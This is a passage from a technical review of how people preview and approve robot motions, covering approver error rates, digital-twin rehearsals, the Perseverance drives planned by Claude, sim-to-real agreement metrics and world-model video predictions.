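Four people are too few to say how often approvers catch failures, and these four had good reason to be suspicious because most of the rehearsals failed. In the collision study, half the motions were bad. A robot good enough to use in a kitchen fails far less often, so its approver would see a smaller share of bad motions than the participants in either study did.

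Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 motions are bad, and that an approver has the headset's average $d'$ of 1.79 and is as likely to reject a given good motion as to accept a given bad one. They would reject about 8 of the bad motions and about 184 of the good ones, so only about 4% of their rejections would be correct. Most people would probably respond by rejecting fewer motions.

In the same model, an approver who tried only to be right as often as possible would reject a motion only when the signs of a collision were overwhelming. This approver would be right 99% of the time but would accept about 95% of the bad motions, which would make them almost useless as a safeguard. An approver's accuracy in a balanced experiment and their overall record are therefore both poor guides to how often they will accept bad motions on the job.

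These figures assume that the preview doesn't affect how critical people are. But a smooth, detailed preview makes the motion look carefully planned, which might encourage overtrust (relying on a system more than its performance justifies) and automation bias (following a computer's suggestion without checking it properly).

No controlled experiment seems to have measured either effect with previews from a learned policy. Rosen and colleagues used recorded motions, and Newbury and colleagues chose grasps by fixed rules. Gad used a classical planner, and Qu and colleagues had a researcher steer the robot along a scripted route. Jiang and colleagues did show operators a learned policy's predictions, but they treated the operators' acceptances as correct, so their labels cannot be used to identify when an operator was wrong.

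The nearest evidence of overtrust is that many participants in the studies by Wang and colleagues and by Unni Krishnan, Lin and Li assumed that the robot would avoid obstacles on its own, although they had not seen it check for them. Neither study compared how many bad motions people approve with and without a preview. A direct test of overtrust would need that comparison, preferably with bad motions as rare as they are in practice.

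Lower workload could increase or decrease false acceptance. Participants in the handover study found the task slightly less demanding with graphics (1.72 against 2.03 out of 5). A preview that is easy to read leaves people more attention for checking the glass, but they may also check less. A low workload score is consistent with either effect.

Questionnaires can also miss brief periods of high workload. Qu and colleagues found no difference in reported workload, but the phone users blinked more and fixated longer, which the researchers interpret as signs of greater mental effort. Participants filled in the questionnaire after a session that also included word puzzles, so their answers may not reflect the moments when they were walking and watching the robot.

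Seeing the same motion again helps people judge it. Gad's participants replayed individual actions and compared them with actions from successful rehearsals. But these experiments were too short to show how accepting hundreds of good motions in a row affects an approver. Participants judged 42 motions in the collision study, completed 12 successful handovers in the study by Newbury and colleagues, and watched 10 rehearsals in Gad's.

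Qu and colleagues expect experienced users to pay less attention to the graphics and more to their surroundings. That is plausible when the graphics show a route on the floor, but with an approval button, experienced users could equally start clicking yes out of habit.

### Teaching people to predict the policy

An approver who knows how a robot tends to behave need not rely on the preview alone, and might be able to guess what the robot will do after the preview ends. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, tried to teach people this with a method from mathematics classes, in which students explain and correct a wrong answer.

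The experiment used two robots that moved on small grids. One, a taxi, had to deliver a package on a four-by-three grid. It lost one point for every action and extra points for mud, and earned points at recharge stations. The other had to reach a destination on a six-by-five grid, where it could save energy by picking up a skateboard. Narayan replaced mud and recharge stations with coloured shapes, so participants had to work out the penalties and rewards from demonstrations.

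Narayan recruited 39 people online and assigned them to three groups. All saw the same demonstrations and practised on the same new grids, with feedback on their mistakes. The control group only predicted the robot's route. A second group also explained its predictions in writing. The erroneous-examples group saw a wrong route, explained what was wrong with it, then gave the correct one and explained it.

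The wrong routes came from mistakes that people often made in an earlier study. A typical one took the taxi through mud, because learners underestimated the penalty for mud relative to the extra moves needed to avoid it.

Everyone took a test straight after the lesson, and 30 people returned for another one 24 to 36 hours later. Narayan counted the routes that were exactly right and also measured regret:

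$$\text{regret} = R(\text{robot's best route}) - R(\text{participant's route}),$$

where $R$ is the total reward minus the costs. Regret gives partial credit, since a route that is one move too long is a better prediction than one that goes through all the mud.

The data supported none of the six hypotheses. The groups did not differ significantly in correct routes or regret on either test, in how much these measures changed between tests, in how much they felt they had learned, or in how taxing they found the task. The average number of correct routes rose between tests in the two groups that wrote explanations and fell in the control group. The difference was not significant ($p = 0.590$), although the abstract says that the findings suggest better retention. With 8 to 12 people per group on the second test, this is weak evidence either way. Narayan estimates that a larger study would need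 at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40.

The written explanations are more informative. Of the 25 people who gave them, 15 reasoned mostly about costs and rewards, for example that a detour to a green shape was not worth the extra distance. These 15 generally predicted the robot better than people who copied earlier demonstrations or restated the goal. But the other groups had only one to four members each, and people who are good at such puzzles may be more likely to reason about costs and rewards.

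The method would be hard to apply to the kitchen robot. The taxi has six possible actions and a short list of costs that fully explains its behaviour, while a VLA produces continuous motion and usually has no such list to discover. The grid robots also have a best route to mark answers against. If a stochastic policy passes to the left of the glass in 70% of its rollouts and to the right in 30%, someone who predicts "left" has correctly learned which route is more common but will still be wrong 30% of the time. A fair test would have people estimate how often the robot takes each route and compare their estimates with many rollouts.

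## Rehearsing the motion in a digital twin

A line drawn over the counter can show the arm clearing the glass, but not the cup slipping out of the gripper on the way. Predicting a slip requires a physics simulator, which calculates forces as well as positions. A digital twin is a simulated copy of one particular robot and its surroundings, kept matched to the real ones.

### How a rehearsal works

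The software first copies the current state of the kitchen. Joint angles come from the robot's sensors, and the positions of the cup, glass and sink come from cameras. Every object also needs a shape, a mass and a friction value, and a realistic appearance if the policy works from camera images. Hickok (2026) built such a twin for a low-cost tabletop arm in *SO-101 Bench*, using a scan of the room and object models made largely from photographs.

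The control software then runs in a loop, as it would on the real robot. The simulator renders what the cameras would see, the policy turns those images into commands, and the simulated motors respond. In Hickok's twin, the policy acts 30 times a second and the physics engine updates 240 times a second, so each command lasts for eight physics steps. At each step, the engine calculates which shapes are touching and how they push on each other.

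Meanwhile, the software records the path of every part of the arm, each contact, and the smallest gap between the arm and each object. Hickok counts a touch when any part of the robot presses on an object with more than 0.05 newtons, a force far too small to notice in an animation. In *MANIGUARD*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) also write safety rules as logical formulas. For example, the robot must never topple an object, and it must close a jar before lifting it. A program checks the rules at every step and records which ones the robot breaks and when.

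The approver watches the result, with contacts and clearances marked, and accepts the motion or changes the plan. After a change, the rehearsal has to start again from a fresh copy of the scene.

### Replaying a path or running the policy

A digital twin can replay a stored path or run the policy itself, and the two test different things. In a replay, the simulated arm follows a fixed list of positions. The approver learns whether that motion hits the glass or drops the cup, and the real robot can then receive the same list.

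When the policy itself runs in the twin, it reacts to what happens there. If a simulated cup slips, the policy may grasp it again. Peng and colleagues tested policies that computed new actions after every eight they executed, so a rehearsal of a long task contained many such reactions. But if the policy is stochastic, the rehearsal shows only one possible rollout, and the real robot may take another route.

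*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) deals with this problem by using the same random seed in simulation and reality. It also averages the policy's results from 20 starting positions within a two-centimetre square around the real one. The average gives a steadier estimate of how likely the robot is to succeed, but it doesn't give a person a single motion to watch and approve.

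### The phantom robots of the space programme

Engineers first simulated a robot's motion for its operator because of communication delays. *Graphics Simulation and Training Aids for Advanced Teleoperation*, by Kim, Schenker and Bejczy, gives an expected round trip of two to eight seconds for signals sent through relay satellites to a robot in low Earth orbit. Operators coped by moving the arm a little, waiting to see the result, and moving it again.

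In 1984, Noyes and Sheridan presented an alternative that Kim and colleagues credit as the original predictive display. The computer sends the operator's commands to both the arm and a model of it. *Review of Teleoperator Research* explains that the computer draws the model over the delayed video, where the real arm will appear one round trip later.

*The phantom robot* (Bejczy, Kim and Venema, 1990), from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), replaced the stick figure used in the early version with a detailed model of a PUMA industrial arm. In a preliminary experiment with a simple tapping task, the phantom significantly improved operators' performance during free motion under long delays. The researchers concluded that general three-dimensional tasks would need two views or a stereoscopic display.

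This kind of phantom gives the operator no chance to approve a motion, because the command is already on its way to the real arm by the time the phantom touches an obstacle on the screen. Kim and colleagues added a separate preview mode, demonstrated on a mock satellite repair, in which the operator could rehearse with simulated arms while the real ones received no commands. The system could record the rehearsal, play it back and then send the recording to the robot. The operator was meant to be able to stop the robot at any time.

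They suggested automatic execution only for motion through free space. They thought manual control might be preferable where the robot had to touch something, because the system's calibration of the surroundings and cameras wasn't accurate enough. Their training simulator calculated contact forces for a peg going into a hole, but assumed no friction.

### Two drives on Mars

Even with a phantom, engineers can't steer a rover on Mars live, because a signal takes about twenty minutes to arrive. They plan a whole drive, send it and see the result later. In December 2025 they used a plan written by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for two drives of the Perseverance rover. According to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the rover covered 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

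Claude worked from orbital photographs and data on terrain slope. It identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, then laid out a continuous path with waypoints, the fixed locations where the rover receives new instructions. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own waypoints, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

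JPL's engineers then ran the commands through a digital twin of the rover to check that they were compatible with its flight software, and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables. According to Anthropic, the simulation checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route. The number of variables doesn't measure how accurately the twin reproduced the ground.

JPL's article says that the AI created the route without input from human route planners, but Anthropic reports that engineers made minor changes before the drive. In the one example it gives, photographs taken from the ground, which Claude had not seen, showed the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the drivers split the route there more precisely. Neither organisation reports that the digital twin caught a mistake.

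The rover's AutoNav system steers around obstacles between waypoints on its own. JPL's animation of the second drive shows the paths it was evaluating as black lines fanning out ahead of the rover. The engineers had therefore approved the waypoints but not the rover's exact path.

JPL published an orbital image of the second drive with the planned route in magenta and the actual route in orange, but did not give the distance between them. Anthropic says the rover successfully traversed the planned path, which establishes that the plan worked but not how closely the rover followed it.

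Checking beforehand mattered because nobody could have intervened in time. The second drive took two and a half hours, at an average of 1.6 metres a minute. With a twenty-minute delay each way, the rover would have travelled at least 65 metres after the trouble began before a command to stop reached it. Unlike people supervising a robot in a kitchen, though, the engineers could rely on the rocks staying where they were between the rehearsal and the drive, and they didn't have to decide in seconds.

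### What goes wrong when the robot handles objects

Friction is a common source of physical error, because a small mistake in its value can decide whether a grasp holds. Two fingers that each press on a cup with force $N$ can hold it against gravity only if

$$2\mu N \ge mg,$$

where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction, $m$ the cup's mass and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. A 400-gram cup needs 3.9 newtons from each finger if $\mu$ is 0.5, but 6.5 newtons if it is 0.3. With a grip of 5 newtons, the cup reaches the sink in a twin that uses the higher value and falls in a kitchen where the lower one is true.

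Many twins use standard values instead of measuring each object. Verma, Cilio and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by building two twins of the same two-armed robot station in *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation*. In the default version, every object had a friction value of 0.5 and the density of water. The collision shapes also filled in hollow objects, so a 350-millilitre mug would weigh about 350 grams whether it was paper or steel, and nothing could go inside it. In the other version, each object had its own estimated size, mass and friction, and a more carefully modelled shape.

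The researchers ran two VLAs on five tasks in both twins and compared the average scores with those from real trials. The default twin's scores were off by 17.5 percentage points on average, and the more carefully built twin's by 7.0. When π0.5 moved a steel cup onto a cutting board, it scored 3.65 out of 10 on the real robot, 3.75 in the carefully built twin and 0.25 in the default one. The twins also differed in their textures and backgrounds, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from friction or mass. The researchers work for the company whose modelling software made the carefully built twin, although an outside firm ran and graded the real trials.

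Even the careful twin failed to match the real robot's results for one combination of model and task. When the VLA MolmoAct2 stacked blocks, it scored zero in 13 of 20 real trials but never in simulation. Changing the fingers' friction, the camera exposure and the controller settings didn't close the gap. Verma and colleagues suspect that the simulated arm responds differently to the same command, a mismatch that better models of the blocks would not fix.

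Soft objects are even harder to simulate because their shape changes as the robot handles them. Hickok's twin contains only rigid objects, so it can't simulate a dishcloth. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) describes twins that simulate soft objects. Verma and colleagues note that the twin became worse at ranking policies when that study's researchers gave a simulated rope a single stiffness throughout instead of fitting each part separately.

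An object that nobody has modelled can be missing from the rehearsal. Verma and colleagues made the background from a video of the station, then removed everything above the table so that objects wouldn't appear twice. If someone prepared the kitchen this way and forgot to model the glass, neither the approver nor the simulated cameras would see it, and the arm would pass through the space where it should be without recording a contact.

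The policy may also behave differently because the rendered images differ from real ones. On Hickok's benchmark, one policy succeeded in 39% of episodes overall but only 18% with unfamiliar backgrounds and robot colours, while two others were hardly affected. Camera errors can also be hard to notice. Verma and colleagues' software rejected six complete sets of runs because the simulated camera was at the wrong height, although the error was not apparent from the scores.

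Finally, a twin goes out of date as soon as something in the real scene moves. If someone pushes the glass ten centimetres while the approver is watching the rehearsal, the clearance shown on the screen no longer applies. Checking the scene again just before the robot starts would detect the moved glass, but not a hand that reaches in afterwards.

### How closely simulated and real runs agree

Researchers usually test a twin by running several policies in it and on the real robot. Hickok did this with five policies trained without data from the real setup, using the same weights and 45 matched object layouts in each case.

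| Policy | Successes in the twin | Successes on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model agent with Galaxea 0.5 | 38 of 45 | 29 of 45 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 30 of 45 | 24 of 45 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 25 of 45 | 11 of 45 |
| π0.5 | 22 of 45 | 8 of 45 |
| MolmoAct2 | 11 of 45 | 7 of 45 |

The policies rank in the same order in both columns, but every policy did better in the twin, by 9 to 31 percentage points. One reason was that the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the robot knocked it out of place more easily. GR00T N1.7 put a single object in the bin in all nine simulated episodes and in three of nine real ones.

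Whether this counts as good agreement depends on the metric. Pearson's correlation, $r$, measures how close the pairs of scores come to lying on a straight line. It was 0.90 here, despite the large gaps, because adding the same amount to every simulated score would leave $r$ unchanged. Spearman's correlation, $\rho$, compares only the rankings. With $n$ policies and no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

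where $d_i$ is the difference between policy $i$'s two ranks. Hickok's $\rho$ is 1.

*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) reports a worse ranking. The simulated benchmark RoboTwin put a model first that had come fourth of five on a real robot, and placed the three models that did best on the robot one rank too low. The squared rank differences add up to 12, so $\rho$ is 0.40. After the researchers fixed faults in how the simulator handled contact, $\rho$ rose to 0.97.

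Spearman's correlation treats every swap alike, even between policies that are almost equally good. The mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, weights each mistake by how much it matters on the real robot:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j\,|R_i-R_j|\,v_{ij},$$

where $R_i$ is policy $i$'s real success rate, and $v_{ij}$ is 1 if the simulator puts $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. For RoboTwin before the repair, this works out at 0.08. The ranking looked poor, but the misplaced model succeeded in 20 of 30 real trials and the best one in 24, so choosing the wrong one would have cost 13 percentage points.

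Simulators vary widely in how well their results agree with those of real robots. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three existing simulators with 1,115 real rollouts of five VLAs and found average $\rho$ values from 0.40 to 0.70. Fine-tuning the policies on data from the best simulator raised its average to 0.875. The higher correlation would help an approver little unless the real robot also ran the fine-tuned policy.

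Twins built for one setup often rank policies better, but the success rates they predict can be too high or too low. In *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), simulation picked the better of two policies in eight of nine comparisons, but its success rates were off by 31 points on average. The twin in *DREAM* (2026) ranked three policies correctly on both tasks but mostly underestimated their success rates by 7 to 14 points. *R2S-Eval* (2026) reports an average difference of only 2.1 points on a two-armed humanoid.

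An approver usually has to judge one motion in one kitchen rather than rank policies, so the useful comparison is between individual simulated and real runs. In Hickok's counts, only 69 (55%) of the 126 runs that succeeded in simulation also succeeded on the robot, while 89 (90%) of the 99 that failed in simulation also failed on the robot. A failed rehearsal was therefore a good reason to reject the motion, but a successful one was only weak grounds for accepting it. About two thirds of the real runs failed, so these percentages would change with a more reliable robot.

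The policies' randomness probably causes some of the mismatches, but it alone should produce about as many in one direction as in the other. In 57 pairs only the simulated run succeeded, and in 10 only the real one did, so most of the excess must come from differences between the twin and the real setup.

The results for safety are more worrying. Peng and colleagues compared three policies in simulation and on a real arm, in 12 matched conditions with 30 rollouts each. Simulated and real results correlated at 0.91 for completing the task and 0.88 for completing it safely, but only 0.09 for how often the robot broke a safety rule. The same kinds of accident did occur in both settings. For example, one policy sometimes knocked an object over before opening a drawer. A rehearsal could therefore show that the arm sometimes hits the glass but not give a usable estimate of how often. The real scenes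 only approximately matched the simulated ones, and an operator judged them by eye, so part of the disagreement may come from the measurement.

### Comparing several simulated outcomes

A twin can also rehearse several plans so that a person can choose between them. *XR-DT* (Wang, Byeon and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for a wheeled robot that shares a corridor with pedestrians. The robot's laser scanner keeps the virtual copy up to date, and people can use the copy to compare predicted outcomes before they select a navigation strategy. A headset then draws the planned route in the real corridor.

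The robot's planner runs rehearsals of its own. In every control cycle it makes many random variations of the current plan, simulates each one and gives it a cost $J_k$, with a high penalty for too great a risk of hitting a person. It then averages the variations with weights

$$w_k = \exp\!\left(-\frac{J_k-J_{\min}}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $J_{\min}$ is the lowest cost, and a smaller $\lambda$ concentrates the weight on the cheapest variations. The robot executes only the first command of the result before the planner starts again. A person who selects a strategy has therefore not fixed the route, and the line in the headset can change while the robot drives.

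The researchers tested the system with people. With one pedestrian in the corridor, the display increased the average minimum distance between person and robot from 0.64 to 0.75 metres, and the pedestrian got through slightly faster. In 53 valid questionnaires, average trust rose from 2.20 to 4.75 out of 5 and perceived safety from 2.87 to 3.54. These results support showing pedestrians the robot's plan, but neither test measured whether comparing simulated outcomes leads people to choose a better strategy.

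Ko and Lin (2026), in *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions*, built the comparison into an approval process for four simulated robot lines that sort surgical instruments. A language model turns the operator's request into a structured specification, and the system generates three candidate strategies from it. The twin runs all three. Software then discards any that break a mandatory constraint and ranks the rest by how well they meet the throughput target. The operator sees the recommended strategy with the evidence for it, and can accept, revise or cancel it.

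Only three of the eight batches that reached simulation produced an eligible strategy. Simulation took 164 seconds on average, which is more practical for a change to a production schedule than for a short task such as a trip to the sink. The researchers played the operators themselves, so it is unknown how well other people would use the evidence. In one test they asked the system to prioritise instruments other than scissors, but the language model turned this into a first-come, first-served rule, so the twin simulated the wrong strategy. An approver who checked only whether the simulated run met its targets could have missed the mistake.

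## Predicted video from learned world models

A digital twin can simulate only the objects that someone has modelled. A world model is a neural network that learns from recorded video how a scene changes when a robot acts. It can predict from a camera image what will happen to a cup, without anyone measuring the cup's shape, mass or friction. The approver watches a short predicted video of the proposed motion, which shows the real kitchen as the robot's cameras would see it.

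### From proposed actions to predicted frames

Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, write such a model as a probability distribution over future frames:

$$p(\text{future frames} \mid \text{current images},\ \text{proposed actions},\ \text{instruction}).$$

Because this is a distribution, the same actions can produce different videos.

The variation comes from how the software generates the frames. During training, it mixes a compressed real video $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

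$$x_\sigma = (1-\sigma)\,x_0 + \sigma\,\epsilon.$$

The network learns to estimate $\epsilon - x_0$ from the mixture, the current image and the actions. To make a new video, the software starts from pure noise ($\sigma = 1$) and uses the network's estimates to remove a little noise at a time until $\sigma$ reaches zero. A decoder then turns the result into frames.

One action chunk gives only a short video. To extend it, the software can pass the last predicted frame to the policy, which proposes another chunk. The world model then predicts its result. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) uses this loop to run policies for long periods without a robot. An approver could watch the whole trip to the sink this way. On the real robot, however, the policy will see real images after the first chunk and may choose different actions from those in the preview.

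A world action model is a policy that predicts future observations as part of choosing its actions. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) describes four designs. The first generates a video and then works out actions that would produce it, while the second generates frames and actions together. Both give an approver a video to watch. The third passes the video network's internal features to the policy without finishing the frames, and the fourth uses video prediction only during training, so neither normally produces a video while the robot runs.

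*GreenWAM* (Sidorov, Kornilov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that generates future video frames and joint positions together, starting from noise and removing it from both at once. The robot executes part of each prediction before the policy replans.

For robots with three cameras, GreenWAM's frames show the head camera's view above two smaller views from the wrist cameras. Such a video can show a cup tipping over or a glass being pushed aside, which a path drawn as a line in a headset cannot. But it gives no clearance in centimetres, and the approver can't walk around it to check the far side of the glass. The preview also leaves out the elbow if the cameras can't see it.

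### When the video does not match the actions

A predicted video can look realistic and still show the wrong outcome for the robot's actions. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) warns that models may generate plausible futures in which contacts are wrong, objects fail to persist or the robot could not perform the action.

To test whether GreenWAM's video follows the actions, Sidorov and colleagues changed only the actions. They kept the first frame of a recording and multiplied the robot's movement away from its starting pose by 0, 0.5, 1 or 1.5. On every robot they tried, larger commands produced more motion in the video. With a multiplier of zero, less than a fifth of the original motion remained.

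In the illustrated example, a humanoid moves a piece of bread to a plate. The bread stays on the table when the multiplier is zero but reaches the plate at all three other settings. An arm that makes half the movement would not normally put the bread in the same place as one that makes one and a half times the movement. The model seems to have matched the arm's motion to the commands more closely than the bread's, perhaps because it filled in the usual ending.

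World models often predict success too readily because their training data contain few failures. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six existing models on 100 successful and 100 failed runs. All six followed the robot's actions less accurately in the failed runs. The researchers' own model, HF-WM, made a similar mistake before they trained it on failures. When they changed the actions so that the gripper let go of a cup, the cup stayed in the air in its predicted video.

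The researchers had few videos of failures to train on, so they altered the actions from successful runs, for example by opening the gripper too early. HF-WM generated four videos for each altered sequence and was rewarded for those that followed the actions and obeyed basic physics. After this training, its video showed the cup falling.

The instruction can also distort the prediction. Tu and colleagues found that descriptive text made the video follow the words instead of the actions, so they gave the model the same generic sentence for every robot task. If the prompt includes "put the cup in the sink", the preview may therefore show the cup reaching the sink even if the proposed actions would drop it on the way.

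Frames and actions that a model generates together may not match. In *EVO-WAM*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked a world action model to put two ducks into bowls of matching colors. One generated video showed the blue duck going into the pink bowl, an error a viewer could have noticed. Another showed the task done correctly, but the accompanying actions did not match the motion in the video.

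To detect such mismatches, the researchers trained a second network to estimate actions from video, then compared its estimates with the generated actions. They used this check to choose training data. On seven unfamiliar simulated tasks, the policy at first succeeded 26.9% of the time. Training on videos that looked successful raised this to 43.7%, and training only on those that also passed the action check raised it to 68.0%. An approval system could use the same check to withhold videos that fail. The check would not catch a video that shows the arm's motion correctly but gets the cup's response wrong.

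### Predicted and executed frames in GreenWAM

Sidorov and colleagues also tested GreenWAM's predictions on 50 simulated tasks. Every time the policy replanned, they compared the predicted head-camera frames with those recorded after the robot had executed that chunk. Some scenes were clean, like those in the training demonstrations, and others had new backgrounds, clutter, lighting and table heights.

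They measured the difference with LPIPS, which compares two images through the internal features of a trained vision network instead of pixel by pixel. For images $x$ and $\hat{x}$,

$$\text{LPIPS}(x,\hat{x}) = \sum_{\ell}\frac{1}{N_\ell}\sum_{i}\left\lVert c_\ell \odot \big(\phi_{\ell i}(x)-\phi_{\ell i}(\hat{x})\big)\right\rVert^2,$$

where $\phi_{\ell i}$ is the normalised feature vector at position $i$ in layer $\ell$, $N_\ell$ is the number of positions, and the weights $c_\ell$ make the score agree better with people's judgements of similarity. Identical images score zero.

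In clean scenes, the policy succeeded in 86% to 96% of episodes, except among the 6% with the largest prediction errors. In the altered scenes, it succeeded in 85% of the episodes with the most accurate predictions but only 27% of those with the least accurate, which made up about a third of the total.

Failure could make later frames harder to predict, so the researchers also looked at the first 100 steps alone. In altered scenes, episodes with accurate early predictions succeeded twice as often as those with poor ones. An approver can't use this score before the robot moves, because it requires frames recorded during execution, but software could use it during the run to decide when to replan.

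The researchers then reviewed 20 failures of each kind. In 19 of the 20 from clean scenes, the predicted video correctly showed what went wrong. In one of those 19, the robot stacked blocks in the wrong order and the predicted frames showed the same mistake, so a viewer who knew the right order could have stopped the robot.

In an example from an altered scene, by contrast, the predicted video did not match what the robot did and would have misled a viewer. The researchers traced 13 of the 20 failures in altered scenes to the policy's perception of the scene. These 13 also include cases where the video correctly showed the robot grasping the wrong object, which a viewer might have caught.

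Approvers would probably catch fewer mistakes than the review suggests. The reviewers knew that each episode had failed and could compare the prediction with the real outcome. An approver would see only one chunk ahead, so the wrong block order might not become visible until just before the robot placed the block. In another correctly predicted failure, the robot never released a block. Each short video of that failure could look like normal progress because the mistake was an omission.

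LPIPS can also miss the details that matter most to an approver. It averages over the whole image, so a blurred background could raise the score more than a small gap between the gripper and the cup.

### Average success and single runs

HF-WM's results look much stronger at first. Tu and colleagues used 540 real runs, one by each of six policies in each of 90 sessions. For each run, HF-WM generated a video from the first image and the actions that the policy had sent to the robot. The language model GPT-5 then judged whether the task had succeeded in the video.

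The predicted and real success rates of the six policies correlated at $r = 0.983$ and differed by 2.41 percentage points on average, or about two sessions in 90. The mean maximum rank violation, the score that weights ranking mistakes by the real difference between policies, was only 0.002. The only mistake was a predicted tie between two policies that really differed by one success. The scoring rule counts a tie only against the better policy, so the average over the six policies is

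$$\frac{1}{6}\times\frac{1}{90} \approx 0.002.$$

Researchers usually build such models to compare policies without running each one on a robot, and these scores suit that purpose. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) uses agreement between predicted and real outcomes across policies as its central measure. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that predictions can help rank policies even if predicted success rates don't exactly match real ones.

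As with a digital twin, good averages are not enough for an approver: a model can get every one right while being no better than chance on single runs. Suppose that three policies each attempt 100 runs, and the model predicts the right number of successes for each policy but picks the successful runs at random. On average, the results would be:

| Policy | Real successes | Predicted successes | Successes in both | Runs predicted correctly |
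|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 4 | 68 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| C | 80 | 80 | 64 | 68 |

The model is wrong about 114 of the 300 runs, even though the correlation is 1 and the average error and rank violation are both zero. If the approver accepts the 50 runs of policy B that the model predicts will succeed, 25 of them fail, which is the same failure rate as without the videos.

*Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* (2026) reports a real case of this kind. Its model predicted video of 105 real runs by seven policies, and the resulting estimates of the policies' success rates were off by an average of 4.76 percentage points. The reported percentages imply that nine real runs succeeded and that people judged ten predicted videos successful, but only three runs were in both groups. An approver who accepted those ten would have started seven runs that failed.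 The model was right about 92 of the 105 runs, and predicting failure for every run would have been right about 96.

Errors can cancel across tasks as well. In *DreamTrue* (2026), a world model predicted 240 simulated runs and overestimated the overall success rate by 0.42 percentage points, or one run, but the average error across 24 combinations of task, policy and setting was 7.08 points. If each combination had ten runs, at least 17 individual predictions were wrong.

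Some models predict the outcomes of single runs better than chance. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) reports that predicted outcomes matched the real ones in more than 80% of cases on average. Tu and colleagues mark disagreements in the example sessions they show but do not report how often HF-WM predicted a single session correctly.

Even that figure would not show how well HF-WM would work as a preview, because the model received actions recorded during the real run, when the policy saw new images after each chunk. If the cup slipped and the policy reached for it again, the recorded actions would include the second attempt, which hints that the first one failed. An approver deciding before the robot moves has no such record, because the policy has not yet chosen the later actions.

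*Robot-Factored World Models via Robot Rendering* (2026) identifies a similar problem with models that use logged joint positions. These logs can reflect contact and corrections during the run, such as an arm stopping short because it hit something, while a real preview has only the commands.

Tu and colleagues also tested HF-WM one decision at a time, with a scoring model in place of a human approver. In 90 simulated tasks, the policy π0.5 proposed four action chunks at each step. HF-WM predicted a short video for each, and the robot executed the chunk whose video scored best. Success rose from 27.8% to 30.0%. The predicted videos seem to have contained some useful information, but using them to choose chunks prevented few failures. The gain may have been small partly because all four proposals were sometimes bad.

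A world model that predicts video accurately for some policies may not do so for others. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a world model tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or exploits the model's errors. After a policy update, an approver would therefore need new evidence that the predicted videos are accurate.

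### Long predictions, contact and touch

Errors build up when a world model continues a video from its own predicted frames. If the predicted cup is a centimetre too far left at the end of one block, the next block starts with the cup in the wrong place. Sidorov and colleagues list this as a limitation of GreenWAM, although the model can generate videos of more than 20 seconds in blocks of about seven seconds.

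The model in *Physical Canvas* (Xing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) predicts eight frames at a time, or 0.8 seconds of motion. A ten-second trip to the sink would take 13 predictions. If each had a 5% chance of introducing a serious error that later predictions did not correct, the whole video would be free of such errors only about half the time ($0.95^{13} \approx 0.51$).

The model refers back to the first camera image throughout the run to limit drift. The researchers also trained it to preserve the scene, using a separate network to detect unintended changes. In their example, the layout gradually drifted without this training but stayed stable with it. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to stabilise long predictions. Its predictions then matched real results more closely, but they still made the tasks look easier than they were on the robot.

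Contact is hard to predict from images because a firm grip and a slipping one can look almost the same. Xing and colleagues' robot has fingertip touch sensors that record how their soft surface deforms. Their model predicts these readings along with the camera images. When they forced the gripper open in a prediction, the block it was holding fell and the touch signal disappeared.

The touch predictions were still too imprecise to show exactly when a grip would fail. The full model's timing errors were 0.66 seconds for the start of contact and 0.60 seconds for its end. Its F1 score for contact events, which penalises both missed events and falsely predicted ones, was 0.45 out of 1.

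Training the model to match the real outcome of each task raised the average correlation between predicted and real success rates from 0.602 to 0.885 across four real tasks. Both versions predicted touch, so the comparison doesn't show how much touch contributed. The correlations also use success rates from batches of 20 scenes, so they have the same limitation as HF-WM's result. An approval display could turn predicted touch into a slip warning, but the researchers gave the touch predictions to policies, not people.

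### Generation time and human viewers

Short predictions can now be fast. An optimised GreenWAM policy that removes noise in four rounds takes 134.6 milliseconds per call on a consumer graphics card. Sidorov and colleagues trained a version that uses one round and takes 35.4 milliseconds. The robot needs only the actions from each call, so decoding the frames for display could add to these times.

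On a real humanoid in familiar conditions, the faster version succeeded 91.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for the slower one. Faster generation can also make the predictions less accurate. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) tested five world models with only two rounds of noise removal. Some models' predictions still agreed with the real success rates and ranking of three policies, while others no longer agreed with either.

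The approver's time is likely to matter more than the computer's for a short preview, because a person needs longer than 134.6 milliseconds to watch a video and decide.

No published study seems to have asked people to approve or reject a robot's motion based on predicted videos. People have judged such videos for other purposes. *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (2026) had people rate whether the actions looked correct and physically plausible, and separately tested execution on a real robot.

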